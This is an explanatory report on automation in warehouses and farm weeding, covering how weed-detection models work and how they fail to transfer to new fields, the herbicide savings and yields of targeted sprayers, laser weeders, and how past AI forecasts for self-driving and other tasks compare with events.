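Ambi Robotics, a California company, makes robots that sort parcels for shipping firms. It reported in February 2026 that they had processed 150 million parcels in 250,000 hours of operation. That is 600 parcels per machine-hour by the company's own figures, much faster than Amazon's Vulcan, but the parcels are already wrapped and the robots don't have to search a crowded shelf for them. The company also advertises "over 99.9% uptime", but uptime measures how much of the time the machines are available, not how often they make mistakes.

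Some companies make the task easier by changing how they store goods. At the British online grocer Ocado, each bin that arrives at a packing station holds only one kind of product, so nobody has to search for the right one. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) describes people doing the packing there, based on a 2020 study, and recreates the job in a laboratory with a soft robot hand. The robot handled apples, tennis balls, cylinders and nets of limes from a bin whose slight tilt kept the pile against one wall. Other robots can collect goods from ordinary shelves without human help if the goods have regular shapes, as shoeboxes do.

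### What people still do, and how many of them

At Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, robots carry shelves, sort parcels and move loaded carts. People pack the orders, load the vehicles and deal with machines that stop or jam. Khan estimated that one Robin arm does sorting work that once took two to seven people. Yet the site has grown from about 1,000 employees when it opened in 2023 to more than 3,000. Amazon attributes the growth mainly to rising demand.

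Both can be true, because the number of jobs depends on the number of orders as well as the labour each order needs. Amazon says its newest warehouses are about 25% more productive. If that applied to Tracy, its 3,000 workers would be doing work that would otherwise take 3,750, so the robots would have removed the need for 750 jobs even though the workforce tripled.

Amazon's total headcount is even harder to interpret because it includes everyone from drivers to programmers. It was about 1.576 million at the end of 2025, according to Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era*. Dr. Web reports that the average number of staff per Amazon warehouse has fallen to its lowest level in 16 years. Automation could explain the fall, but so could Amazon opening many small sites.

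Internal Amazon documents obtained by The New York Times in 2025 estimated that automation could let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 and 600,000 by 2033, as *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* recounts. These figures count jobs that growth would otherwise have created, not planned dismissals. Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's ideas. Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, had told Fortune (2025) that a warehouse with 1,000 workers would not employ fewer as robots like Vulcan took on more, because higher productivity would bring in more orders and the robots would still need people to deal with errors and unusual cases. The documents and Brady's forecast are compatible if orders grow fast enough, but the documents imply far fewer workers per order.

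Robots also change the jobs that people still do. A study in *ILR Review* found that Amazon warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries than warehouses without them, but 77% more minor ones. It covered 2016 to 2019, when the robots mostly carried shelves. Pickers no longer had to walk to the goods, but the next shelf was waiting as soon as they put an item down.

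## How does a machine tell a weed from a crop?

The first commercial weeding machines worked only where every living plant was a weed, so they didn't have to tell plants apart. Neural networks have since allowed machines to weed among growing crops. The networks are accurate in fields that resemble their training images but often far less accurate elsewhere, which makes weeding a good test of how well a learned skill carries over to new conditions.

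### Any living plant against bare soil

Farmers often have to kill weeds in fallow fields, where no crop is growing. A machine there only has to detect living plants against bare soil or stubble, a task known as green-on-brown.

Chlorophyll, the pigment that plants use for photosynthesis, absorbs most visible light, including red. The cell structure of a leaf strongly reflects near-infrared light, which people can't see. Satellites use this contrast to map vegetation, as NASA's *Measuring Vegetation (NDVI & EVI)* explains. Weed sensors compare the same two kinds of light, and a common way to do so is the normalised difference vegetation index:

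NDVI = (N − R) ÷ (N + R),

where N is the near-infrared light coming from the ground and R is the red light. Suppose a leaf reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 5% of red. Its index is 45 ÷ 55, or 0.82. Dry soil that reflects 30% and 22% has an index of 8 ÷ 52, or 0.15. If a cloud halves both kinds of light, neither figure changes.

The simplest sensors take one reading for a whole patch of ground. The index is only 0.22 if a leaf fills a tenth of the patch, and 0.17 if it fills a fiftieth. A machine that sprays above 0.2 would catch the larger weed and miss the smaller one. Lowering the limit to 0.16 would catch both, but slightly different soil might then set off the sprayer.

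Researchers developed such sensors in the early 1970s for thinning sugar beet, and spot sprayers have used them on large fallow fields since the 1990s, according to *Weed detection to weed recognition* (Coleman, Bender and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of work. McCarthy, Rees and Baillie (2010) described a commercial sensor, WeedSeeker, that compares red and near-infrared light, and a rival with its own lamp under a shade. The shade improved accuracy by keeping the lighting constant, much as warehouse owners do.

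The method fails once the crop is up, because a soybean leaf has much the same index as a weed, so the sensor would trigger the sprayer along every row. *Weed recognition technologies* (2021), published by Australia's grain research body, GRDC, concluded that neither reflectance nor simple colour limits could work in dense grain crops, where plants overlap.

### Shape, colour and position in the row

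Detecting weeds among growing crop plants is called green-on-green. Early programs for it relied on properties that researchers chose by hand, such as the shape of a leaf. One common measure of shape is

roundness = 4π × area ÷ perimeter².

A circle scores 1, while a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide scores about 0.26, so a cutoff of 0.5 would separate round leaves from blades of grass. But if two round leaves touch, the program may measure them as one long shape.

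In 1999 Lee, Slaughter and Giles tested a tractor-mounted system that used leaf shape to tell weeds from tomato plants. Coleman and colleagues report that it recognised 73.1% of the tomato leaves and 68.8% of the weeds while moving at 1.2 kilometres an hour. Programs of that period took 100 to 200 milliseconds to process an image, which limited most machines to about two kilometres an hour.

Colour worked for some crops. One program used the dark red stems of cotton seedlings to distinguish them from green weeds. However, changes in light and soil colour interfered with the program, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Deep Learning Applications in Cotton Industry*.

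Position was more dependable. If a crop grows in straight rows, a machine can treat anything green between them as a weed. In 2021, Su and colleagues found up to 92% of the weeds between rows by aiming a camera into the gap, even in wheat, whose leaves overlap heavily. This rule misses weeds that grow in the row, beside the crop.

By the 2000s some programs scored 97% on images taken in controlled light, but reviewers saw the variety of real fields as the main obstacle. A thistle looks different when it is young, short of water, in shadow or half under a leaf, so programmers had the same difficulty describing it as they had describing a car at a junction. A 2008 review by Slaughter, Giles and Downey found that hand-chosen features worked poorly across this variety. Coleman and colleagues, citing a 2011 study by Golzarian and Frick, add that the problem remained even when weed experts helped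 choose the features.

### Learning from labelled fields

The solution was again deep neural networks, which researchers first trained to identify weed leaves in 2015. They used convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across the image, multiply each weight by the brightness at that point and add the results. For example, a row of weights −1, 0 and 1 gives 0 on an even patch of soil with brightness 20, 20, 20, and 60 at the edge of a leaf, where the brightness is 20, 20, 80. Training sets the weights, and later layers combine edges into leaf tips, veins and whole plants.

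One way to label an image is to draw a box around each plant, which is quick and accurate enough for a sprayer. Labelling every pixel as soil, crop or weed also captures the plant's shape, but takes much longer. *WeedsGalore* (Celikkan, Kunzmann and colleagues, 2025) presents 156 drone images of a maize field near Potsdam labelled this way, containing about 12,200 plants. Three experts reviewed the labels. Such work needs people who know plants, but they make mistakes too. In one test, trained plant consultants had an error rate of 12%.

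The finished network also has to run on the machine, without waiting for a data centre. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture*, Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues (2026) timed three sizes of a recent network that draws boxes around plants. The three versions took between 3 and 12 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. The largest was only slightly more accurate than the middle one, which took 6 milliseconds.

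They trained and tested the networks on seven public collections of images. The middle-sized network had these results when the training and test images came from the same collection:

| Images | Detections that were correct | Plants found |
|---|---|---|
| Garden weeds | 95% | 97% |
| Twelve weed species in cotton | 94% | 84% |
| Palmer amaranth, a common weed | 92% | 88% |
| Five weed species on fallow land | 90% | 87% |
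| Maize and weeds | 87% | 85% |
| Maize, beans and weeds, seen from a robot | 75% | 73% |
| Mixed crops and weeds, partly in greenhouses | 74% | 77% |

The first column of percentages is precision and the second is recall. Overlapping leaves can create a large gap between the two. *Weed Detection Using Deep Learning*, a review, cites a network with 86% precision but only 46% recall because leaves hid so much.

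### What happens in a new field

Zdraveska and colleagues then tested each network on the collections it had not been trained on. They scored the results from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines precision and recall and is higher when the boxes fit the plants tightly. The networks averaged 0.603 on images from the same collection as their training images and 0.148 on images from other collections. The highest score across collections, 0.562, was between two that both include Palmer amaranth.

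Part of the drop may be harmless, because people draw boxes differently from one collection to the next and a sprayer doesn't need a tight box. But Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, used a looser standard for the boxes and still found a steep drop. They photographed cotton fields from a drone at 25 feet and compared the images with three existing sets. On a scale of 0 to 100, a network trained on soybean fields scored 76.8 in soybeans and 7.5 in cotton. A network trained on cotton scored 57.8 in soybeans, but most of the other transfers scored below 10.

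Celikkan and colleagues tested a change of field, year and growth stage together, while keeping the crop and the drone the same. Their score measures how well the pixels match:

overlap = area marked by both the model and people ÷ area marked by either.

If the model and the reference labels each mark 100 pixels as weed and agree on 80 of them, the overlap is 80 ÷ 120, or 67%. The average overlap for soil, maize and weeds was between 79% and 83% on the original field, depending on the cameras, and 52.6% on the new field. Models trained on other researchers' images scored only 17% to 29% on the new field. The best of these was trained on drone images of sugar beet and the worst on hand-held photographs of maize, so matching only the crop or only the type of camera was not enough.

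Weather seems to matter less. Coleman and colleagues cite a maize detector whose combined score for precision and recall fell from 98.5% under cloud to 94.6% in sunshine. The large losses occur when the species, the camera position or the whole look of the field changes.

### Attempts to make the models transfer

One remedy is to train on more varied images. When Zdraveska and colleagues trained a single network on all seven collections, its scores rose slightly for garden weeds and Palmer amaranth, but it still did badly on the images taken from a robot. This test is easier than a new field because the network had trained on images from every collection in the test.

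Labelling a few images from the new field can work very well. With 25 small labelled images of soybeans, Prabhakar and colleagues raised the cotton-trained network's score on soybeans from 57.8 to 80.0, slightly above the score of a network trained only on soybeans. But 25 images of cotton raised the soybean-trained network's score on cotton only from 7.5 to 9.4. Cotton was hard in any case, since even a network trained on all the cotton images scored only 37.4.

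Software can also adapt to a new field from unlabelled images, which would save the farmer the work of labelling them, but the results were erratic. One method raised the score from 31.8 to 42.3 for one pair of datasets and lowered it from 57.8 to 50.3 for another. The researchers used standard settings, so careful tuning might improve the results.

Artificial images are another way to reduce labelling. *Advancements in Weed Mapping* (2025) describes how some researchers paste cut-out plants onto pictures of soil, and *CropCraft* (2025) presents software that generates whole fields. Networks trained only on CropCraft's artificial fields did clearly worse on real photographs, especially on weeds, probably because the species differed. Adding 20 real images improved the weed score by 11.9%.

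The most ambitious remedy is a general model of plants. *FoMo4Wheat* (2025) tested several large crop models on scenes with 16 weed species among eight crops, and all did worse than on simpler tasks such as separating plants from soil. Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company that makes laser weeders, announced a much larger model in February 2026, trained on 150 million labelled plants. Customers can adapt it to their field within minutes by picking two or three pictures on a tablet. Previously, according to SlashGear's *New AI Model Lets Farm Robots Identify Weeds*, labelling and retraining took about 24 hours when a new weed appeared or a familiar one looked different in other soil. The company's announcement included no measurements of accuracy in new fields.

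The public tests probably exaggerate the difficulty for commercial machines, because the companies have far more images. In 2022, no public weed collection listed by Coleman and colleagues had more than about 30,000 images. But the companies' histories suggest the same problem. John Deere, the American farm machinery maker, launched its See & Spray sprayers in 2021. They first targeted weeds on fallow land, then in maize, soybeans and cotton. Wheat, barley, canola, sugar beet and edible beans followed only with the 2027 models, according to AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026).

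A weeding machine that has to be extended one crop at a time is weaker evidence about AI timelines than one that could weed any field. A farm worker who knows what a lettuce looks like can weed a lettuce field full of unfamiliar plants. If Carbon Robotics' model can do nearly as well from three pictures, that will be stronger evidence of general ability than a high score in one crop.

### How quickly the machine must decide

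See & Spray has cameras along a boom up to 120 feet wide, and onboard processors that open individual nozzles over the weeds. It works at up to 15 miles an hour, according to John Deere's *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024). That is 6.7 metres a second. If a camera is aimed at the ground one metre ahead of the nozzle, the time available is

1 metre ÷ 6.7 metres per second = 0.15 seconds, or 150 milliseconds.

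Suppose that the camera needs 20 milliseconds to take and transmit an image, the network 12 to process it, the valve 30 to open and the droplets 50 to reach the plant. That adds up to 112 of the 150 milliseconds available, so the computer should wait the remaining 38 before opening the valve. An error of 10 milliseconds would shift the spray by almost 7 centimetres. The programs of the 1990s would have needed most or all of the 150 milliseconds just to process the image. At 1.2 kilometres an hour, though, the tomato machine takes three seconds to travel one metre.

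Speed also blurs the picture. During a one-millisecond exposure, the ground moves nearly 7 millimetres past the camera, more than the width of many grass seedlings, so the camera needs very short exposures and plenty of light.

Deere's newest version has cameras at the front of the sprayer, which detect weeds sooner. Countryman, an Australian farming newspaper, reported that this version also allows faster targeted spraying and has lights along the whole boom. If the cameras looked three metres ahead instead of one, the computer would have 450 milliseconds to respond. But the machine would have to track its own movement over a longer distance, and a 2% error in its speed would put the spray 6 centimetres off.

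### Sprayers, lasers and hoes

A sprayer needs the least exact information. Each nozzle wets a patch of ground, so the network only has to find one weed in the patch to treat them all. If it finds 80% of weeds and its misses are independent, it will miss every weed in a patch with three weeds only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Detection scores for single plants can therefore understate how well a sprayer works, though they can also overstate it because test images seldom include the dust of a working field.

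Carbon Robotics' machines use a laser to heat and destroy a weed's meristem, the growing point at its centre. Plants don't grow symmetrically, so a narrow beam aimed at the middle of the leaves can miss the meristem. The first model had 20 cameras and carbon dioxide lasers that could fire every 50 milliseconds. Even at one kilometre an hour, the machine moves 14 millimetres in that time, so it has to keep correcting its aim. The energy needed to kill a weed depends on its species and size.

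Mechanical weeders can instead locate the crop plants and hoe everything else. Garford, a British manufacturer, makes one with electric motors that speed up and slow down each hoe within milliseconds to match the gaps between plants. *The robotic technology revolutionising weed control*, in Farmers Weekly, gives the maker's figures as six plants a second with an accuracy of one centimetre. At that rate, with lettuces 30 centimetres apart, the machine would travel at 6.5 kilometres an hour and cover one centimetre in under 6 milliseconds. Such a machine doesn't need to recognise unfamiliar weeds, but it will cut down any crop plant it fails to recognise.

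### How sure the software must be

The network estimates the probability that each plant is a weed, and the machine treats the plant if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, the machine treats more of the weeds but also more of the crop.

The best setting depends on what each mistake costs. Let W be the loss from leaving a weed alive, beyond what treating it would have cost, and C the loss from treating a crop plant. Leaving the plant alone costs p × W on average, while treating it costs (1 − p) × C. The two are equal when

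p = C ÷ (C + W),

so the machine should treat every plant above that probability.

Many American maize, soybean and cotton varieties tolerate herbicides that kill the weeds around them. Spraying such a crop plant by mistake wastes perhaps half a cent of herbicide. If a surviving weed costs five cents, the machine should spray any plant whose probability of being a weed is above a threshold of 0.5 ÷ 5.5, or 9%. A laser that hits a lettuce by mistake destroys a plant worth 50 cents, so its threshold should be 50 ÷ 55, or 91%. The table below uses an invented field of 1,000 weeds and 10,000 crop plants, and its last two columns give the total cost of the mistakes.

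| Threshold | Weeds treated | Crop plants treated | Cost with tolerated herbicide | Cost with laser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 360 | $2.80 | $181.00 |
| 50% | 900 | 60 | $5.30 | $35.00 |
| 90% | 750 | 10 | $12.55 | $17.50 |

The sprayer and the laser use the same network, but the sprayer does best at the lowest threshold and the laser at the highest. More weeds survive at the laser's threshold, so the grower has to accept them or send the machine through again. Celikkan and colleagues' model mistook 13% of the maize in their original field for weeds. If the herbicide were one that maize tolerates, those mistakes would waste some spray, but a laser acting on the same labels could ruin the crop.

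The calculation works only if the probabilities are right, and in a new field they may not be. That model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about half a percentage point on the original field and 13 points on the new one. Celikkan and colleagues reduced the 13-point gap to 9 by running the network five times on each image, switching off a random half of the signals between certain layers each time, and averaging the outputs. This also raised the overlap score from 52.6% to 58.8%. Where the five outputs disagreed, the model was often wrong, so a machine could leave those plants alone. Most of the disagreement was in the weediest parts of the field, where a farmer would least want the machine to skip plants.

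## How well do weeding machines work on farms?

A farmer judges a weeding machine by how much herbicide it saves, how many weeds survive and how it affects the harvest. Field trials and company figures suggest that sprayers that target weeds often halve the use of some herbicides. There is less evidence on surviving weeds and yields. A person usually still drives the machine.

### Acres and machines

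Farmers used See & Spray, John Deere's camera-guided sprayer, on just over a million acres in 2024 and more than five million in 2025. John Deere (2025) reports that users in 2025 applied nearly 50% less non-residual herbicide, which kills weeds that have already come up. Total herbicide use fell by a smaller percentage because many farmers also apply residual herbicides, which stay in the soil to stop seedlings from establishing and have to cover the whole field.

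American farmers planted about 189 million acres of maize, soybeans and cotton in 2025, according to USDA's *Acreage* (2026). Five million acres is 2.6% of that, but the true share is smaller because the five million include land in Canada, as the Deere manager Josh Ladd told PNW Ag Network. More than 1,000 machines covered those acres, at roughly 5,000 acres each.

Use grew again in 2026. In Deere & Co.'s *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Deanna Kovar, who heads its large-farm equipment business, said customers were using the system on "significantly more acres" and saving more than half their herbicide, but she gave no figure for the acreage. About a third of the North American sprayers on order had the system, nearly twice the previous proportion. These orders are better evidence of its value than the savings claims, because farmers placed them when they were short of money. Deere expected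 the industry's sales of large farm machines in the United States and Canada to fall by 15% to 20% that year.

European companies also sell targeted sprayers. *Targeted herbicide spraying systems* (Ugljic, Mobli and colleagues, 2026) describes some of them, including One Smart Spray, from Bosch BASF Smart Farming in Cologne. The Dutch company Rometron makes WEED-IT, which sprays any living plant on fallow land.

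### Herbicide savings in field trials

*Herbicide Efficacy of Spot Spraying Systems in Fallow and Postharvest* tested WEED-IT and the American WeedSeeker on wheat land in the Pacific Northwest while no crop was growing. On average, the machines applied 53% less spray than they would have with every nozzle open. But WEED-IT still used 281 litres per hectare, twice the 140 of an ordinary uniform pass, because its nozzles delivered 494 when all were open. WeedSeeker used 74. The machines used less than a uniform pass only when they sprayed about 42% of the area or less.

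A trial in maize found a larger saving as early as 2016. *Dicotyledon Weed Quantification Algorithm for Selective Herbicide Application in Maize Crops* describes a research robot that worked through 299 plots, half of them with extra weeds sown in. The robot estimated how much ground broadleaf weeds covered and sprayed accordingly. It used 65% less herbicide than uniform spraying, with no measurable loss of effect.

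Some researchers photograph the field from a drone first and then spray from a map of the weeds, as in *Agronomic and Technical Evaluation of Herbicide Spot Spraying in Maize* (Allmendinger, Spaeth and colleagues, 2024). *Towards reducing chemical usage for weed control in agriculture* reports a trial of this method in a season with unusually many weeds, when it left only 26% of the area unsprayed. The sprayer kept its nozzles shut over 78% of the ground that the map marked as clean. Most of the error occurred where spraying started and stopped.

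Deere's figure of nearly 50% is well within this range, although none of these trials used its machine.

### Why savings vary

Suppose that weeds grow at random, with an average of d per square metre, and that the sprayer wets an area A around each one. A point in the field stays dry only if no weed grows within an area A around it. That area contains dA weeds on average, and the probability that it contains none is e^(−dA). Therefore

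sprayed share = 1 − e^(−dA).

If the machine sprays 0.25 square metres for each weed, it sprays 22% of the field when there is one weed per square metre and 63% when there are four. The sprayed share grows more slowly than the number of weeds because the sprayed areas overlap.

Real weeds often grow in patches, where the sprayed areas overlap even more. The table compares weeds scattered at random across the whole field with the same number scattered at random within one-fifth of it.

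| Average weeds per square metre | Sprayed share, whole field | Sprayed share, weeds in one-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% |
| 4 | 63% | 20% |
| 10 | 92% | 20% |

Ugljic and colleagues counted 44 to 68 weeds per square metre on untreated plots. If weeds that dense were scattered at random, a targeted sprayer would wet nearly all the ground. Targeted spraying therefore saves much herbicide only where weeds grow in patches or have already been thinned, for example by a residual herbicide.

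The formula also shows how easily savings can change from year to year. John Deere reported an average saving of 59% in 2024. With random weeds and the same A, that corresponds to 2.1 weeds per square metre, and a saving of 50% corresponds to 2.8. A third more weeds would explain the whole drop in 2025. In Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Farmers see big returns with John Deere See & Spray* (2025), Deere similarly attributed the drop to a wet spring that had brought up more weeds.

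A machine can also save herbicide by missing weeds. In a field with four weeds per square metre, a machine that detects only 80% of them sprays 55% of the field, compared with 63% for one that detects them all. The spray also hits some undetected weeds that grow close to detected ones, but 9% of all the weeds escape it. A savings figure therefore means little without a count of the weeds that survive.

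### Weeds that survive

Earlier trials cited by Ugljic and colleagues found that targeted sprayers controlled weeds about as well as uniform spraying. Their own experiments, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, show how a weed that the software recognises can still survive if only one nozzle sprays it. In 2023 and 2024 they pushed a small spray boom without cameras through soybean plots at two sites. Two weeks after spraying, they rated weed control at more than 92% where three neighbouring nozzles had sprayed, but 78% where only one had.

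See & Spray opens several overlapping nozzles over a weed, while One Smart Spray opens a single nozzle that sprays evenly. Opening more nozzles kills more weeds but saves less herbicide. If three nozzles wet three times the area that one does, the share of the field sprayed rises from 22% to 53% at one weed per square metre.

Wind and rough ground make spraying less accurate. In a closed shed, the researchers placed cards that change colour when wet under the boom and used a fan to create a 10-kilometre-an-hour crosswind. With three nozzles, the wind cut the share of the card covered by droplets from 58% to 29%. Raising the boom from 53 to 76 centimetres, about as far as a wide boom can swing on uneven ground, cut coverage in the wind from 32% to 18%.

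Other weeds survive because the cameras miss them. A seedling may fill only a few pixels, and dust from the wheels can blur the image. Waiting until the weed is bigger makes it easier to see but harder to kill, and by then the crop's leaves may hide it. A 2025 update lets See & Spray target weeds that stick out above the crop late in the season, but the cameras still can't see weeds hidden under the leaves.

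Grass weeds in cereals are difficult for weeding machines because the crop is also a grass. Fertilizer Daily (2026) reported that Deere's newest system supports barley only for "broadleaf applications", which means it targets broadleaf weeds. The robot in the 2016 maize trial had the same limit, since maize is also a grass. By contrast, AgriNews reported that Deere's new function for varying fungicide rates works in any crop because it only measures how much living plant material is present.

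A few surviving weeds can matter a great deal the following year. A large waterhemp, a common weed in American soybeans, can shed 200,000 seeds or more. One plant per acre would add about 49 seeds to every square metre if the seeds spread evenly. Uniform spraying leaves survivors too, so a useful comparison requires weed counts from the same field over several years with each method, not just a rating two weeks after spraying.

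### Costs and yields

Deere charges $5 for each acre the machine leaves unsprayed in a growing crop, and $1 on fallow land. Suppose a farmer with 1,000 acres of soybeans would normally spend $15 an acre on non-residual herbicide, and the machine leaves half the ground unsprayed. The farmer saves $7,500 on herbicide and pays a $2,500 fee, which leaves $5,000 towards the cost of the equipment. If the herbicide cost only $5 an acre, the fee would use up the whole saving.

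The effect on yield could be worth much more than the saving on herbicide. Deere paid universities and other outside researchers to run trials in seven states. Soybeans treated with See & Spray yielded an average of two bushels an acre more than soybeans sprayed uniformly. At an assumed price of $10 a bushel, that would be worth $20,000 on the same farm, four times the herbicide saving left after the fee. A plausible explanation is that See & Spray exposes the crop to less herbicide, which can slightly injure even crops that tolerate it.

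The result deserves some weight because outsiders ran the trials. But Deere's announcement gives only the average and the best result, 4.8 bushels, and a farmer also needs to know how often there was no gain. Beck's Hybrids, a seed company, found a yield benefit in a separate study.

### Lasers

Laser weeders, such as those made by Carbon Robotics, use no herbicide and don't disturb the soil. *A Review of Robotic Weeding Modalities for Site-Specific Weed Management* describes them as most promising for organic farms, for herbicide-resistant weeds, and for weeding close to the plants in high-value vegetable crops.

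Their main limitation is speed. *Laser weeding of common weed species* calculated that a 50-watt laser needs 0.8 seconds per weed at the highest dose tested. At 300 weeds per square metre, that is

300 × 0.8 seconds = 240 seconds, or four minutes, per square metre.

WeLASER, a project funded by the European Union, planned to use 500-watt lasers. If ten times the power cuts the time to a tenth, one such laser would still need 67 hours to weed a hectare with that many weeds, and a little over two hours with ten weeds per square metre. See & Spray scans a hectare in about 43 seconds. A machine with many lasers finishes sooner than one with a single laser, but it usually has to return several times because new weeds keep emerging until the crop covers the ground.

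Lasers work best on very young weeds, which are also the hardest for a camera to find. If the soil is too wet to drive on for a week or two, the weeds may grow too large for the laser to kill. Perennial weeds are even harder to kill. Andreasen, Vlassi and Salehan (2024), in *Laser weeding*, explain that couch grass grows back from its underground parts after a laser burns off the shoots, so killing it may take many treatments.

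Laser weeders make more sense for vegetables than for maize, because an acre of lettuce is worth far more than an acre of maize and vegetable growers would often otherwise need a crew to weed by hand.

### The person in the cab

A sprayer that recognises weeds doesn't necessarily drive itself. Deere sells satellite steering that keeps a machine on its line and can turn it at the end of a row, but a person normally sits in the cab. The driver fills the tanks, decides whether it is too windy to spray and watches for people, ditches and power lines. A loaded sprayer weighs well over ten tonnes, so a driving mistake can do much more damage than a missed weed.

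In 2026 CropLife asked Jenni Badding, a Deere spokeswoman, whether a sprayer would work fields without a driver by 2030. She expected more automation "on the road to autonomy" but named no product or date.

However, the driver can't check the machine's decisions about weeds, because See & Spray scans more than 230 square metres a second with 36 cameras. The machine therefore already recognises weeds unsupervised, within set limits, although the driver still supervises the sprayer as a whole.

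See & Spray's use on five million acres is strong evidence that machines can recognise weeds at commercial scale. It is weaker evidence about when AI will replace workers, because See & Spray mainly replaces herbicide and the farmer still needs one driver. A weeder that replaces a hand-weeding crew saves far more labour, even if someone still has to drive it.

Smaller robots can both weed and drive themselves. *Sensing and Perception in Robotic Weeding* describes an electric prototype that hoed at 0.16 metres a second, about a fortieth of See & Spray's top speed. A light, slow machine can stop within centimetres, which makes it much easier to leave unattended. But if the prototype hoed a strip 75 centimetres wide, it would take about 23 hours to cover a hectare, so a large farm would need a fleet and someone to look after it.

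## What did forecasters predict about these tasks, and who was right?

AI researchers who gave dates in 2016 and 2019 typically expected machines to match human drivers in about ten years, and car companies promised it sooner. A prominent sceptic predicted in 2018 that door-to-door driverless taxis would take at least 14 years. Almost nobody gave a date for warehouse work or weeding. The claim that machines have beaten expectations assumes that informed people thought all three tasks were decades away, but the dated forecasts for driving mostly contradict this.

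The assumption probably comes largely from people who called driving hard without saying how long it would stay hard. Levy and Murnane wrote "at present" and Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote "foreseeable future", but neither pair gave a year, so nobody can score their claims.

### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers asked when machines would reach various abilities, 352 replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that truck driving could be automated by 2027 and a 50% chance that a retail salesperson's work could be automated by 2031.

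How these dates compare with events depends on the wording of the survey questions. The survey's organisers called an occupation fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts (2022), a research group that repeated the survey, told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and asked how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do the job. For single tasks such as folding laundry, "feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year if it chose to.

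To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n,

where Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to the event happening by year t. The published date is the year in which F reaches 50%. It need not be a date that many people believed in. If half the respondents were certain of 2022 and half of 2040, F would stand at 50% for all the years in between.

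Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023 almost the same questions. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ran a survey in 2019 that asked directly about cars. It asked when an autonomous vehicle would "drive better than the median human across a wide range of driving conditions", meaning more safely and efficiently. The table gives the year by which each group saw an even chance.

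| Task or occupation | Asked in 2016 | Asked in 2019 | Asked in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | – | about 2035 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | – | between 2031 and 2035 |
| Driving better than the median person | – | 2029 | – |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 2029 | by 2033 |
| Building any LEGO set from the instructions | 2024 | 2028 | by 2033 |
| Beating the fastest runners over 5 kilometres, on two legs | 2028 | – | by 2033 |
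| Wiring a new house | – | – | 2040 |

The 2023 respondents' date for truck driving is an estimate based on its rank between two tasks that were both 12 years away, according to an earlier version of the paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). The 2022 respondents gave nearly the same date for truck driving but put retail work about three years later than the 2023 respondents did.

The 2019 column is less comparable with the others. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions. They asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", which should come later than when it becomes feasible, and they allowed specialised hardware for the LEGO task. Only 18 people gave dates for the driving question. Half of their answers fell between 5 and 19 years, and the full range was zero to 50.

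None of the driving forecasts has clearly failed yet. Aurora briefly ran trucks with an empty driver's seat in 2025, but a truck driver also secures loads, couples trailers and deals with breakdowns, so 2027 looks too early for the whole job. The researchers gave only an even chance by 2027, though, so one late arrival wouldn't show that they had judged badly. The 2019 forecast has three years left. Waymo's record on injury crashes would satisfy the safety half of the question in the places where it drives, but closed freeway lanes, floods and snow keep it from covering "a wide range of driving conditions".

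The result is clearer for household work. In 2016, folding laundry was among the five milestones that respondents expected soonest, with even odds by early 2022. In 2023, respondents expected 23 other tasks to come sooner, including writing a top-40 pop song. The 2016 respondents had not expected machines to prove publishable mathematical theorems until around 2059, and they underrated the difficulty of handling a shirt. Many of them seem to have overlooked Moravec's paradox, the observation, by then about thirty years old, that physical skills can be harder to automate than abstract reasoning.

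In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to drive trucks in about 11 years. In 2023 they expected it in about 12, so seven years of work on self-driving vehicles had not made it seem any closer to them. They had become more optimistic about AI in general, though. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the launch of ChatGPT, their date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

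Zhang and colleagues also tested the 2016 answers as a set. The probabilities implied that about four of the milestones would be met by January 2022, and two were. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. The two milestones, poker and a collection of Atari games, were both met earlier than respondents had expected.

These dates should be read with wide margins of error. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), only 15% of the researchers contacted replied, even though they were offered $50. How the question was asked mattered even more. Respondents asked to name a year when machines would outperform humans at every task gave an even chance of it within 17 years, while the answers of those asked for probabilities by fixed years implied an even chance within 34. Forecasts that can double depending on how the question is asked can show that researchers did not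 think self-driving trucks were 50 years away, but they are too imprecise to distinguish 2027 from 2032.

### What the industry promised

Company executives were far more confident. In August 2016 Ford said its cars without steering wheels would carry ride-hailing passengers in 2021. That October Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford closed Argo AI, the company developing its self-driving system, in 2022. Tesla's taxi service began in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in each.

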